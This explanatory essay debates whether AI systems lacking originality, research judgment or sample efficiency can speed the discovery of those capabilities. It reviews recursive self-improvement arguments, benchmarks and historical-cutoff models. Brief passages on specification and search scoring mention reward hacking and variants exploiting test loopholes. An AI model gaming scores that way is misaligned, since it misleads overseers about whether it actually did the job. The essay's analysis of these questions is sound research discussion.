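# Whether AI systems lacking a key capability can help discover that capability

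## The argument and the objection

Many researchers expect current AI methods to fall short of full human ability because the resulting systems lack something that people have. The missing capability might be real originality, sound judgment over months of research, or the human ability to learn from a handful of examples. Nobody has settled which, and some researchers doubt that anything is missing. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, gives roughly even odds that AI still needs one or two big ideas, according to Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*. The companies looking for such ideas already use AI in their research. The dispute is over whether AI systems that lack the capability can help discover it.

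Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, has given both answers within a year. People who expect advanced AI soon often argue that AI companies only need to build a superhuman AI researcher, and then a million copies of "automated Ilya" (after Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI) can work out how machines should learn from experience. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) compared this argument to the old joke about the business that loses money on every sale and plans to make it up in volume. People have searched for the algorithm behind general intelligence for most of a century, and Patel found it "super implausible" that a machine without a child's basic learning abilities would find it. Eleven months later, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) concluded that AI as good as the best human AI researchers was only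 a couple of years away, and possibly only a couple of months.

### What AI researchers do, and how they train models

The daily work of AI research is fairly ordinary. A researcher proposes an idea, decides whether to test it ahead of others with the computers available, writes the code, runs the experiment and interprets the result. Residual connections, now a standard part of large neural networks, are an example. Very deep networks were training worse than shallower ones. The proposed fix was to let each layer add its output to its input instead of replacing it, which takes about one line of code. The remaining work was to train networks with and without the change, compare their errors, and decide whether the gain would hold at larger sizes. Researchers usually test at small scale first because full training runs are too expensive to use on untested ideas.

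AI systems have advanced more on some of these steps than on others. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) list software engineering, making datasets and optimising a defined score among the things AI can already do. They think the obvious gap is carrying out a research project from beginning to end.

A language model is a neural network, a huge collection of simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit's activity influences another's. The weights start out random, as Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains, and training adjusts them bit by bit until the network does something useful. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model predicts the next fragment of text across an enormous body of mostly human writing, and the weights are adjusted slightly to reduce each error.

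Developers then apply reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. The model attempts a task, and if it succeeds, it receives a reward and training adjusts its weights to make similar attempts more likely. At first, people supplied the rewards by marking the answers they liked. Increasingly, developers use verifiable tasks, which a program can check easily and reliably, such as writing code that must pass tests or producing a mathematical proof. Transformer credits this method with much of the recent progress in reasoning, coding and computer use. It works less well in open-ended situations, where no move is clearly right and it is hard to tell which action deserved the reward.

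A model's weights freeze when training ends. The model can still use whatever it reads during a session, and often gets noticeably better as the session goes on, but nothing carries over into the weights. The missing ability is called continual learning, which means lasting improvement from experience after training ends, as a person improves on the job. Patel (2025) complained about its absence in June of that year, after spending more than a hundred hours building small language-model tools for the podcast's post-production. Patel rated the models five out of ten at those jobs and saw their failure to improve as the main problem. Patel compared this to a saxophone class in which each student gets one attempt and leaves at the first mistake. The teacher then writes notes for the next student, who has to play Charlie Parker without any practice.

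Simply continuing to train a model can cause problems. In September 2026, Patel (2026) brought together three people who build models for *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*: John Schulman of Thinking Machines, Beren Millidge of Zyphra and Charlie O'Neill of Baseten. According to a Chinese account of the conversation by 张, *我们距离RSI还有多远？*, O'Neill said that after a few hundred small updates on examples, a model begins to lose general abilities it acquired earlier. Updates by reinforcement learning change the weights far less, so they preserve more of those abilities but add little new knowledge.

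### The two arguments

A near-human system, in what follows, means an AI system that matches skilled people at much of AI research but lacks at least one capability that fully human-level AI needs. The argument that such systems will speed up the search then runs:

1. Current methods will produce near-human systems.
2. The missing capability depends on some method (a training procedure, an architecture, a kind of data) that AI research can discover, given enough work.
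3. Near-human systems can do much of that work without having the capability themselves. (The two sides part here.)
4. So the discovery will come sooner than it would if people searched alone.

The objection keeps the first two premises and replaces the third:

1. Current methods will produce near-human systems.
2. The missing capability depends on some method that AI research can discover, given enough work.
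3. The part of the work that decides this discovery takes the missing capability itself, so near-human systems cannot do it. (The two sides part here.)
4. So the discovery will come at roughly the pace of the people searching for it, however many near-human systems assist them.

In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, Zvi quotes a very plain version of the first argument from Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the people behind the scenario *AI 2027*, who was replying to Patel's June 2025 essay. Kokotajlo agreed with most of Patel's description of the models. Their one serious disagreement was about when AI would learn continually as people do. Patel gave even odds of this by 2032, and Kokotajlo by the end of 2028. Kokotajlo attributed the difference to acceleration, arguing that once AI codes better than any human, algorithmic progress will speed up, and an innovation that feels as if it belongs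 to 2032 will arrive later in the year AI reaches that level. The four-year gap therefore comes entirely from premise 3.

O'Neill has voiced the opposite worry. Today's combination of architecture and reinforcement learning may be far from the best learner a chip could support, and the next step up may need an invention that existing AI can't help with, in which case progress stalls. Nathan Lambert, who writes about how labs build language models, takes a milder view in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* (2026). Lambert expects superhuman engineers of large computing systems within a few years, and much easier experimentation as a result, but doesn't expect this to make the models "dramatically different in nature". Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind scientist who now heads Convergent Research, accepts the logic of the first argument but doubts its timing.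 Marblestone told Transformer that scaling up need not solve continual learning directly, since a scaled-up model might invent the solution by doing research. Marblestone thinks this is unlikely any time soon, because it will be too hard for language models to step outside the methods that produced them.

The two conclusions differ on how much sooner AI help would bring the capability, not on whether it will ever be found. People have invented new paradigms before, and Scott Alexander points out in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten) that even someone who thinks AI needs another breakthrough as large as the language model should not assume it is far off. Premise 3 is therefore a matter of degree. A near-human system might write all the code and run all the experiments while a person supplies the one thing it lacks, and the search would still go faster than before, though perhaps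 not by much.

The word "discovery" in premise 2 also suggests a single event, which Patel did not expect. In December 2025 Patel thought continual learning would arrive the way learning from examples in a prompt had, with an impressive first version followed by years of improvement. Reaching human level would take perhaps another five to ten years. If that is right, a near-human system would have to help with a long series of improvements rather than make a single breakthrough, and each improvement might also repair some of what the system lacks.

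Patel's essay also argued from how the AI companies behave. They were paying a supply chain of firms to build practice environments in which models learn to use web browsers and spreadsheets. Automating a researcher like Sutskever doesn't require teaching a model to make slides, so Patel inferred that the companies themselves expect models to go on learning poorly on the job. This is suggestive at best, because a company that expected an automated researcher within two years would still want something to sell in the meantime.

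### Three candidates for the missing capability

The objection is only as good as its account of what is missing, and its supporters have at least three different things in mind.

One capability that models are said to lack is novelty. Yuan Cao, a former DeepMind scientist who now runs the startup Unreasonable Labs, compares a language model to a net whose mesh gets finer with more data and parameters but always has holes. On this view, models can only combine or adapt existing ideas. Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind puts the idea in logical terms in a position paper called *LLMs can't jump*, which 冷眸 (2026) translates and explains for Chinese readers in *把爱因斯坦的知识喂给大模型，它能发明相对论吗？*. Zahavy grants that models are good at induction (finding patterns in data) and deduction (deriving consequences from axioms), but argues that they lack abduction, the leap to a new axiom that would explain something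 surprising. Zahavy's example is general relativity. Newton's theory of gravity fitted the observations almost perfectly when Einstein began his work, so a machine that learns by reducing its errors would have had almost no error to reduce. In *LLMs can't do frontier science because they can't invent new language*, Harry Collins, a sociologist of science, instead thinks discovery requires membership of a community of working scientists, who invent new language for problems that nobody foresaw.

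Telling invention from recombination is hard in practice. Cao's company reported that when an engineer asked its system for a 3D-printed sheet that was strong, flexible and light, it produced a layered lattice modelled on a butterfly's wing. Transformer's reporter and editor then gave the problem to Claude Opus 4.8, a language model with none of Cao's additions, and got designs that looked similar to their untrained eyes. Scientists had been publishing papers on butterfly-wing lattices for decades.

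Another candidate is research judgment, which many researchers call taste. It is skill at choosing problems, designing experiments and interpreting their results. In 张's account of the September 2026 conversation, Schulman said that weak judgment still holds models back in research and engineering. O'Neill distinguished research with a clear, measurable target from open-ended research, where nobody can specify the target in advance. The example was the origin of the GPT models. DeepMind had been trying to solve intelligence through games when Alec Radford, at OpenAI, chose to train a network to predict the next token in a large amount of text. O'Neill attributed that jump to intuition rather than optimisation. Millidge was thinking of stamina. A system that drives its own research has to repeatedly set a goal, pursue it and judge the result, and do so for a long time without going off course.

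Another capability is sample efficiency, or learning from few examples, which means how little data or practice a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. This is closest to what Patel meant by the abilities of a child. Transformer's reporter qualified for a driving test in Florida with 50 hours of supervised practice, while the driving system of Waymo, the robotaxi company, has covered more than 200 million miles on real roads and billions more in simulation. The comparison slightly overstates the human advantage, since a teenager starts those 50 hours after years of seeing and moving about in the world, but the gap is still enormous. Sutskever, whose copies were supposed to close it, is among those who stress it. In an interview Patel published a week before the "automated Ilya" essay, Sutskever said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people".

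In a reply to Patel that Zvi also quotes, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt thinks this gap is mostly one of degree rather than kind. Greenblatt guesses that people learn on the job by noticing when something went well or badly and adjusting, which resembles reinforcement learning. Greenblatt thinks models do this worse because they judge their own work less reliably and learn less from each lesson, but that both weaknesses are shrinking. If Greenblatt is right, a near-human system already has some of the capability, and anyone raising the objection would need to show that this is not enough.

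### Where the argument came from

The debate goes back to a paragraph in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), by the British mathematician I. J. Good. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones still. Good called the result an intelligence explosion and the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make".

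This objection does not apply to Good's argument, because Good defines the machine as better than people at everything, so it has no missing capability. For the same reason, the argument does not cover machines that surpass people at some things and fail at others. Good recognized the difference, and wrote that computers had the advantage in speed and accuracy for routine calculation, while people had the advantage in imagination.

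Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI, argued for a lower requirement in the 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. According to its chapter *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, AI does not have to do everything, only AI research, which needs no robots or laboratory. Aschenbrenner described that work as a cycle of reading the literature and coming up with ideas, implementing experiments to test them, and interpreting the results. Aschenbrenner also argued that many of the decade's breakthroughs had been simple, even hacky, citing residual connections and a jump in training efficiency that came from correcting a mistake in earlier work. An automated researcher, one that carries an idea from proposal to test with little human direction, could run in perhaps a hundred million copies, which Aschenbrenner asked readers to picture as "100 million automated Alec Radfords". O'Neill cites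 Radford's choice of next-token prediction as an example of the kind of jump nobody knows how to get from a machine.

The simple breakthroughs on the list all improved a kind of system that already worked, so they do not show that whatever is missing now will be just as simple. Aschenbrenner also assumed that automated researchers would match human experts at the whole job of AI research, though he conceded that the last tenth of it might be especially hard to automate, and guessed that this would cause a delay of a couple of years. Good assumed even more, a machine better than people at everything. The claim now in dispute assumes less than either, since the capability that a near-human system lacks may well be part of AI research.

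### What Patel changed

Patel changed position while keeping almost the same complaint about the models. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, which answered critics eleven days after Patel announced the reversal, Patel (2026) wrote that the models lack basic learning capabilities, that this does impair their productivity, and that they remain worse than people at almost everything. In Patel's example, GPT-6 can solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics but cannot do the job of Patel's video editor.

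Patel gave up the idea that this stands in the way of AI research. The November essays give two main reasons, which are that AI research has plenty of measurable goals and that AI had just quickly solved many problems of that sort in mathematics. In this argument, systems that are unusually good at machine-learning research but mediocre elsewhere would make as much progress in a single year as separated GPT-3 from GPT-6, and the result would be a system that learns and works as broadly as a person. Patel still accepts the first two numbered premises but has switched from the objector's version of the third to the other one.

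Patel changed his forecast by years, although his opinion of how well the models learn on the job barely changed. His change of mind is useful mainly because it isolates the point at issue. It does not settle the question, since he is one commentator and Lambert looked at the same autumn's systems without changing his view.

### What a judge has to settle

The two sides disagree about whether finding the missing capability requires that capability, either at every step or at some decisive one, so an assessment of the claim should begin there. The answer may differ for novelty, research judgment and sample efficiency, so anyone who raises the objection should be asked which one they mean.

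Even if a system can search for a capability it lacks, it still needs a way to tell whether it is making progress. It is unclear whether anyone can measure progress toward the capability itself, or only progress on a proxy metric that may not reflect it.

The remaining question is what AI systems have done so far at each step of research, from proposing ideas and choosing among them to coding, running experiments and interpreting the results. How well a system does at one step is poor evidence of how well it will do at the others.

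The last question is how much time the help saves. This depends on the acceleration factor, which is the speed of research with AI help divided by its speed without it. The factor has to be estimated specifically for the search for the missing capability, which may go faster or slower than AI research in general.

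## Does finding the capability require having it?

People who raise the objection rarely defend its third premise, that the decisive part of the search requires the missing capability. In December 2025 Patel relied on humans' long failure to find an algorithm for general intelligence. But the people who failed all had the learning abilities of a child, so their failure isn't evidence that a searcher needs those abilities. A reader commenting on Steven Byrnes's *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), an essay on the possibility of a much more powerful kind of AI, wrote that inventing a better paradigm "presumably requires" language models to surpass human researchers first.

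The premise that only something with a capability can find that capability can't be true in general. People have the capabilities in dispute, and there was a time when nothing on Earth did, so some process without them must have produced them. An objector can still defend the narrower claim that a near-human system, with the computing and time an AI company can give it, will not find this particular capability. That claim needs its own argument, because it depends on how much ability, computing and time the discovery would take.

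### Evolution and game programs

Evolution produced human learning. Organisms vary at random, those with helpful variations leave more offspring, and the cycle repeats. No step involves foresight. *How Was Nature Able to Discover Its Own Laws—Twice?* describes nature as "the ultimate technologist" and points out that even simple organisms exploit natural laws without knowing they exist. So a search can produce an excellent learner even if nothing in the search learns that way.

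An AI company can run far fewer tests than evolution did. Evolution had billions of years and an enormous number of organisms, each of them a test. A company has to train a model to test a learning method, and it can afford many tests at small scale but very few at full size. It is also hard to know how lucky evolution was. Only creatures that learn as people do could ask that question, so the fact that evolution succeeded here is weak evidence of how often such a search succeeds. But a near-human system, unlike evolution, has read the literature and can guess which changes are worth trying. That should cut the number of trials enormously, though nobody knows whether it would cut them enough.

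Game programs, by contrast, can play better than their designers. No member of the IBM team behind Deep Blue could have beaten Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion whom the program defeated in 1997. With Go, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On Acemoglu And AI*, designers build a program that is good at learning and let it play itself a vast number of times, until the learning algorithm has become a Go-playing one. They don't even write the strategy. The designers need to know how to build a learner and how to tell who won, but they don't need to play well.

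But the programmers had general intelligence, and they used the broad skills of originality, judgment and quick learning to produce one narrow skill they lacked. A near-human system would instead have to use many narrower skills to produce one of these broad skills. Go also has a perfect measure of success that takes almost no computation, and research on learning may not.

Evolution succeeded without intelligence through a huge number of trials, while the programmers, who had plenty of intelligence, needed comparatively few. A near-human system falls somewhere between them. These cases suggest that more trials can make up for less intelligence, and the objector's best claim is that a near-human system would need too many trials to be practical.

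### What can stand in for a missing capability

Searching for a capability may not require that capability, may require it but allow a substitute, or may require it and allow no substitute. For example, a deaf engineer designing a hearing aid can lay out the circuit without hearing. Checking the sound does require hearing, but a microphone or a colleague can do the checking. Without instruments or colleagues, the engineer couldn't complete that step. The objection holds only in this last case, or when the substitute takes so many resources that it is effectively unavailable.

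An AI system searching for a more sample-efficient learning method mostly doesn't seem to need sample efficiency itself. It can write and test a method that learns from ten examples even if it needed ten thousand to learn the same thing, much as someone who is slow at languages can design a good language course. Poor sample efficiency matters more when the system interprets results, because a project gets only a handful of full-size training runs to learn from. Extra small runs can make up for this as long as their results predict those of large runs.

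A system with frozen weights can use notes in place of continual learning, writing down what it finds and reading it back at the start of the next session. The amount it can read has grown fast. According to The Long Context, language models took four years to expand their long-term memory a thousandfold, and only two to make a comparable gain in short-term memory (the context window, meaning the text a model can take into account at once). But notes can only record what somebody can put into words. A reader of the newsletter Understanding AI argued that people have to practise some things, and that a model does no better at a user's own task than written instructions allow, unless the next model is trained on that task.

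The usual proposal for insight is to make a great many attempts. In *LLM Daydreaming*, Gwern sketches one way to do this, modelled on how ideas come to people whose minds are wandering. A program draws two facts at random from a large store. A model looks for a connection between them that isn't obvious, and a second model, the critic, scores the result for novelty, coherence and usefulness. Good results go back into the store, where they can be paired with everything else. Pairs may therefore be enough, because three ideas can be combined in two steps if one of the pairs was interesting by itself.

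Nearly all of this work is wasted. A store of a million facts contains about 500 billion pairs. Based on the human brain, Gwern guesses that the background search might take up to twenty times as much computation as ordinary thinking, and that a good system might cost a hundred times as much per task as the bare model. Few people would pay that much for a chatbot, but a company looking for the next paradigm might.

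The critic's errors are a bigger problem than the cost of the attempts. Suppose one attempt in 10,000 produces a valuable idea. Then 30,000 attempts give a 95% chance of at least one, and about three on average. If the critic wrongly passes one bad idea in a hundred, about 300 bad ideas get through as well, and someone has to find the three good ones among them. Substituting many attempts for insight therefore requires better judgment. If the chance per attempt is zero, as Zahavy's argument about new axioms roughly implies, more attempts don't help. A later section covers the evidence on whether models' ideas go beyond recombination.

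Quick, small-scale tests can partly replace judgment. A system that can't tell which of fifty ideas is best can try all fifty. This works well if each test takes an hour, but badly if each takes a month and a large share of the company's computers. It doesn't work at all if nobody can say what a good result would be. *Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence* argues that automated researchers will be unable to evaluate success on tasks they don't yet understand. Even when people understand a task, specifying exactly what counts as success takes a lot of work. jay kruer (2026), in *why i'm still bearish on LLMs after navier-stokes*, reports that chip projects typically employ about three engineers on specification and validation for each one on design. In kruer's opinion, only rigorous specification by experts will stop models from reward hacking, or earning a high score without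 doing the job.

The objection is thus most plausible when the missing capability is judgment about long, expensive, open-ended work. Even then, human researchers can stand in, since they have all the capabilities in question, but there are few of them. If a thousand researchers each made fifty decisions a day for Aschenbrenner's hundred million automated ones, each automated researcher would get a decision about once every five and a half years. Human researchers can steer a modest number of projects, but not the huge workforce that the boldest versions of the first argument assume.

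### A three-month project with a shared log

To see how much notes can help, suppose a company has a system work for three months on a method that would let a model update its weights after each job without losing older abilities, the problem O'Neill described. The system works in eight-hour sessions and forgets everything after each one. Run back to back, that is about 270 sessions. The system starts each session by reading a shared log and ends it by adding a thousand words. The finished log is as long as three novels, which a large context window can hold.

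In the first two weeks, the system reads the literature, picks a few existing methods to compare against, and gets them running. The log is all it needs for this work, because in session 20 it can look up which papers it read in earlier sessions, why it rejected certain methods, and where the working code is.

Over the next month, the AI system tests sixty variants of its own idea and logs the settings and result of each. The log is better than a person's memory for this, because a person wouldn't remember the settings of all sixty runs.

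Then variant 31 goes wrong. Partway through training, the model loses half of its earlier skills. The session writes that the variant failed through severe forgetting and that nobody should pursue it. The training curve also showed some of the lost skills starting to return just before the end, but the session left this out because it didn't seem important. A month later, another session has a related idea, reads the entry and drops the idea. A person who had watched the run might have remembered the odd curve at that moment. They could not have noted the lesson earlier, because they would not have seen its relevance until the new idea came up.

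Better record-keeping solves part of this. The company can save every curve and every version of the code, and require log entries to separate observations from conclusions, so that a later session can re-examine the evidence if it has a reason to. But if a bug in the second week made one method look worse than it was, every later session starts from the wrong ranking. A new session does have the advantage of having no earlier conclusions of its own to defend, and it would make sense to have some sessions rerun early experiments without reading the original conclusions.

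Better records don't give the system practice. By session 270 it has far more information about the project than it had in session 1, but it is no more skilled. By contrast, people who spend three months watching runs fail get quicker at noticing when one is about to. The amnesia patient Henry Molaison had almost the reverse problem. Over several days he got better at tracing a star seen in a mirror, but he never remembered having tried it before. The log also doesn't give the system the experience of making wrong calls, suffering the consequences and adjusting, which another reader of Understanding AI argued is why an experienced person's hunch deserves trust.

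Running more sessions at once makes the log harder to use. Twenty in parallel would produce more than five million words, so someone would have to summarise the log, and deciding what a future session will need takes judgment. The company could train its next model on tasks from the log, which would turn some of the lessons into skills, but only after a few months. If the project produced even a crude version of the intended method, the company could try it on the system that found it.

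### Amnesiacs and the bear case

Gwern thinks forgetting may explain nearly everything. Gwern compares models with frozen weights to people with anterograde amnesia, who can't form new memories, and knows of no such person who produced a major novelty. Such a mind can't get far from what it already knew, so it won't produce anything very new.

This is a good argument, but the sample behind it is poor. Amnesia of this kind is rare and usually follows an illness or injury that does other harm, and hardly anyone with an intact memory produces a major novelty either. AI systems can also quickly read three novels' worth of notes and work as a thousand copies, which an amnesiac can't do.

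The essay's starting point, that language models had never produced a breakthrough, is also out of date. In October 2026 OpenAI released a large batch of AI-generated mathematics, and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, wrote of "the clever new ideas in all 372 of these papers". Amnesia evidently doesn't rule out new ideas, though it may still rule out those that take months to reach. The solution of a Millennium Prize problem that impressed Patel so much took 88 hours, so there was little time for forgetting to be a problem.

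Thane Ruthenis (2025) argues instead, in *A Bear Case*, that a model can seem full of good ideas because the person using it picks out the sensible ones and chooses where to go next. The person adds very little information this way, but the result depends on it, and Ruthenis argues that models left alone would pick the right idea no more often than chance. One of his examples is a reported AI discovery in which the scientists had chosen the problem because they knew an easy result was waiting. Ruthenis counts that choice as about 90% of the work. The scientists then selected the correct hypothesis from the several that the model had generated. On this account, the reports credited the model with judgment that the scientists had supplied.

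Ruthenis predicted that further reports of AI systems innovating by themselves would also prove misleading or cherry-picked. That prediction has failed in mathematics. He had allowed for this, writing that if mathematics were solved, he would not know what followed and his other predictions might fail too. Mathematics isn't solved, but it is much closer to being solved than he expected. kruer, writing in September 2026 with the Navier–Stokes result (a Millennium Prize problem about fluid flow) in mind, makes the strongest remaining version of the objection. A famous conjecture is the ideal case for a machine because mathematicians have already stated exactly what to prove and spent decades checking the statement. Nobody has written such a statement for continual learning.

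### Whether small steps can get there

If the missing method is a few small improvements away from current ones, a system with mediocre judgment could reach it by trying many changes and keeping those that help. In a long argument about this in the comments on *A Bear Case*, a reader suggested that intelligence might come from gradual changes to language models, since human intelligence had come from gradual evolution. Ruthenis answered that small changes to a genome can lead from any organism to any other, with every form in between able to live, and that small changes to a network's weights work in much the same way. Ruthenis argued that inventors have no such path from one technology to another. Nobody got to the aeroplane by improving carriages, or to the atomic bomb by tinkering with TNT. Ruthenis also cited the jump from early, fully connected networks to the transformer, the design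 behind today's language models.

The replies challenged that example. Attention, the transformer's central mechanism, had already been used successfully in machine translation for three years when the 2017 transformer paper combined it with several other ideas. Patel reports that the AI researcher Sholto Douglas thinks someone could have invented the transformer two years earlier. Commenters also cited a speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed score as fast as possible, in which 21 separate innovations had cut training time by a factor of 15.

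Ruthenis withdrew the claim that there is no continuous path through the space of technologies. He still held that big advances usually come from outside the leading line of work, by combining insights from neglected ones, just as cars developed from other machines and not from horses.

This concession supports the first argument. If a new paradigm comes from joining existing ideas from distant fields, then finding it is recombination, and Patel thinks AI became so good at mathematics through great persistence and a superhuman ability to connect ideas from adjacent fields. Byrnes, who believes a much more powerful paradigm could exist, concedes that sudden breakthroughs which could have come many years earlier are rare. His examples include wheels on suitcases and the "torpedo" baseball bat of 2025. Neither required a rare ability. People hadn't tried them, or hadn't seen that they were worth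 trying. A large number of cheap, tireless searchers would help with trying ideas, but Ruthenis says models can't see which ones are worth trying. So even if the steps are small, the case against near-human systems still depends on the claim that they lack this judgment.

### Helping the people who have it

All of this concerns a system that works mostly alone, but the first argument also covers a system that speeds up people who supply what it lacks. Ruthenis's own forecast is compatible with this. He expects language models to serve as tools, making a senior programmer with models like one with a team of juniors. He also expects someone to find the missing approach in roughly five to fifteen years, because he thinks few insights remain. Faster experiments could shorten that wait even if people supplied all of those insights. To resist this, an objector has to argue that the human part of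 the work takes up almost all of the time.

The parts of a job that AI speeds up least sometimes take up much of the time. In *Scattered thoughts on how doing math feels these days*, dynomight (2026) estimates that AI makes the writer about 50% more productive at mathematics, although it often does in minutes what used to take hours. The rest of the job, such as thinking of theorems worth proving and reorganising the argument until it is clear, has sped up much less. Similarly, a plane that flew ten times faster would not make a trip from London to Rome nearly ten times shorter, because the passenger still has to get to the airport and wait to board. But the 50% comes from automating parts of an old routine, and dynomight thinks the work could go much faster even with a human still involved.

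## Can progress on the missing capability be measured?

Many trials can replace good judgment only if there is a reliable way to tell which trial went best, such as survival in evolution or the final score for the Go programs. AI systems already find better algorithms this way, mostly where a program can time or check the result. If people can score progress on the missing capability, the main remaining obstacle is the resources needed to run the trials. Otherwise, more trials only produce more candidates that someone has to judge.

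Roberta Raileanu, who leads Google DeepMind's open-endedness team, thinks AI research is stuck on this problem. In a talk summarised in Air Street Press' *Beyond hill climbing* (2026), she argued that good search algorithms exist for any task with a reward, but that nobody yet knows how to reward novelty, taste or a promising dead end.

A score is also less reliable for picking the winner of a large search than it is in ordinary use. Suppose a company tries a thousand variants of a training method, and real quality and quirks of the test contribute equally to the spread in their scores. The winner will typically owe about half of its lead over the average to quirks. If one variant exploits a loophole that raises its score more than any real improvement could, that variant wins, and each extra variant makes this more likely. This is a case of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good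 measure once it becomes a target.

### Scoring a learner on text

Sample efficiency looks the easiest of the three candidates to measure, because it is already defined as a quantity. Suppose a company wants a training method that needs half as much data. The standard score is the model's loss on held-out text, which the model didn't see in training. The company takes the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, then averages over the text. A probability of one in four gives a loss of two bits, and one in eight gives three.

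To compare a new training method with an old one, the company trains a model with the new method on 10 billion tokens, then checks how many tokens the old method needs to reach the same loss on held-out text. If the old method needs 20 billion, the new one is twice as sample-efficient by this measure. The test needs little compute, runs automatically and is hard to fake, as long as the held-out text stays out of the training data.

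Both methods must use the same data. Patel and Jerry Han, a Princeton student, compared training datasets from 2019 to 2026 with model architectures from the same years, and found that more of the progress in pretraining came from the data. The public datasets had improved mainly through better filtering and better synthetic data (training text that a program generates). A drop in loss from one year to the next is therefore weak evidence that anyone has built a better learner.

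Loss is also an average over ordinary text, most of which takes no new learning to predict. Comparing the loss early and late in a long document would give a sharper measure, since a model that learns from what it reads should predict the later pages better. But even this comparison would barely register some of the discoveries people care about most. *LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) uses general relativity to argue against the idea that discovery is compression, the search for a short program that explains the observations. The best-known anomaly at the time was a drift of 43 arcseconds per century in Mercury's orbit, so a score based on prediction error would have put Einstein's theory barely ahead of Newton's.

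A model can also learn a lot from data without finding the rule behind it. The computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan and colleagues gave a model of orbital mechanics several simulated planetary systems, all obeying Newton's laws. 张 (2026), in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, reports that the model learned something but produced a different, incorrect law of gravity for each system. Mullainathan wants scores for AI scientists to include a theory's simplicity and breadth as well as its accuracy. That would be an improvement, but someone would have to decide how much accuracy to give up for simplicity.

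### A game the player has never seen

Patel also suggests measuring how fast a system masters an unfamiliar video game, which comes closer to what people mean by learning like a child. ARC-AGI-3, a public test of this kind that the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, consists of turn-based puzzle games without instructions. The player has to try things, work out what counts as winning, and then win. The games require only very basic knowledge, and people can solve all of them.

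AI systems took about six months to catch up. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 at a usage cost of about $19,000, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. It used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels, partly by turning each game into a compact set of logical rules and inventing its own shorthand to track what was happening. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, has since reached 100%, as Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026*.

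These scores depend heavily on the software around the model. ARC Prize's standard set-up lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. An alternative set-up preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses it when the session gets long. At maximum effort, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with notes and 98.6% with its reasoning preserved. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the same effect in the older GPT-5.6 Sol. In one game, no leading model on the official leaderboard had passed the first level, but GPT-5.6 Sol finished all six once OpenAI switched on the two settings. NVIDIA (2026) raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30% to 100% by building a complete agent system around it.

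The gap between 62.7% and 98.6% is relevant to the three-month project with a shared log, because even in a short puzzle game, a model evidently loses something it needs when it has to rely on its own notes. Preserving the model's reasoning between moves seems fair, since human players remember their thoughts. But a company comparing two learning methods would have to use the same set-up for both, because otherwise it would mostly be measuring differences in software.

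A near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 is good evidence that a model can quickly work out a small, self-contained world, but poor evidence that it can learn a job. The score is based on how many actions the model takes, which leaves out its practice before the game, and nothing it learns in the game changes its weights. Two months after GPT-6 Astra outplayed the median tester, Patel was still saying that GPT-6 couldn't replace a video editor.

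### General relativity from old books

In February 2026, at an AI summit in New Delhi, Hassabis proposed testing for general intelligence by training a model only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it can come up with general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Patel's version moves the cutoff back to 1700 and measures how fast the system gets there. The earlier date makes the test far harder because the model would have to reconstruct two centuries of physics and mathematics on the way. Physicists in 1700 had very little that would help beyond Newton's *Principia*, while those in 1911 also had special relativity, the mathematics of curved spaces and the unexplained drift in Mercury's orbit.

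Both versions would work well as a final test but poorly as a target for automated search, because almost every candidate fails. If a thousand learning methods all score zero, the scores don't show which came closest, so the search has no guide to what to try next.

It is also hard to run. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) explains that telling a modern model to pretend it is 1911 doesn't reliably remove what it knows about later events, so researchers have to train a new model on old text. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes the best known of these, a 13-billion-parameter model trained on text from before 1931. Although the paper calls such models free of contamination "by construction", some old documents are misdated and scanning introduces errors. 张 reports that the team's 1930 model could sometimes answer questions about the 1950s.

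*A Language Model from 1913* (2026) shows how to check for such leaks. Its test set contains 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025. If a model correctly recalls an event from after its cutoff, later text has probably leaked into its training data. The test also measures the surprise of each event for the model, in bits per byte of text. For the historical models, surprise starts to rise around the cutoff date, as expected.

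Nobody has come close to passing the Hassabis test. Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained a model on text from before 1900. Hla then gave it observations such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, along with the thought experiment about a lift that helped Einstein towards general relativity. According to 张, the model once proposed that light breaks up into a large number of independent pulses, which is close to the idea of the photon. But it mostly failed, imitating the language of old physics without understanding how the phenomena were related.

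Levine and colleagues also tried an easier test. They showed their historical models a few short programs in Python, a modern programming language, and asked for new ones, giving each model a hundred attempts per problem. The models produced some correct programs. In *Talkie and Claude (no, the other one)*, Sloan (2026) points out that a smart person from the 1930s could learn Python without trouble, and judges that talkie "can't, not really".

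These models are small, so their failures are weak evidence of what a leading model would do with the same cutoff. But the shortage of old text is informative, because a learner with human sample efficiency would have plenty of material. Talkie trained on 260 billion tokens, while somebody who read eight hours a day for fifty years would get through roughly two billion words. Einstein made his discoveries after reading perhaps a hundredth as much as talkie, and probably much less.

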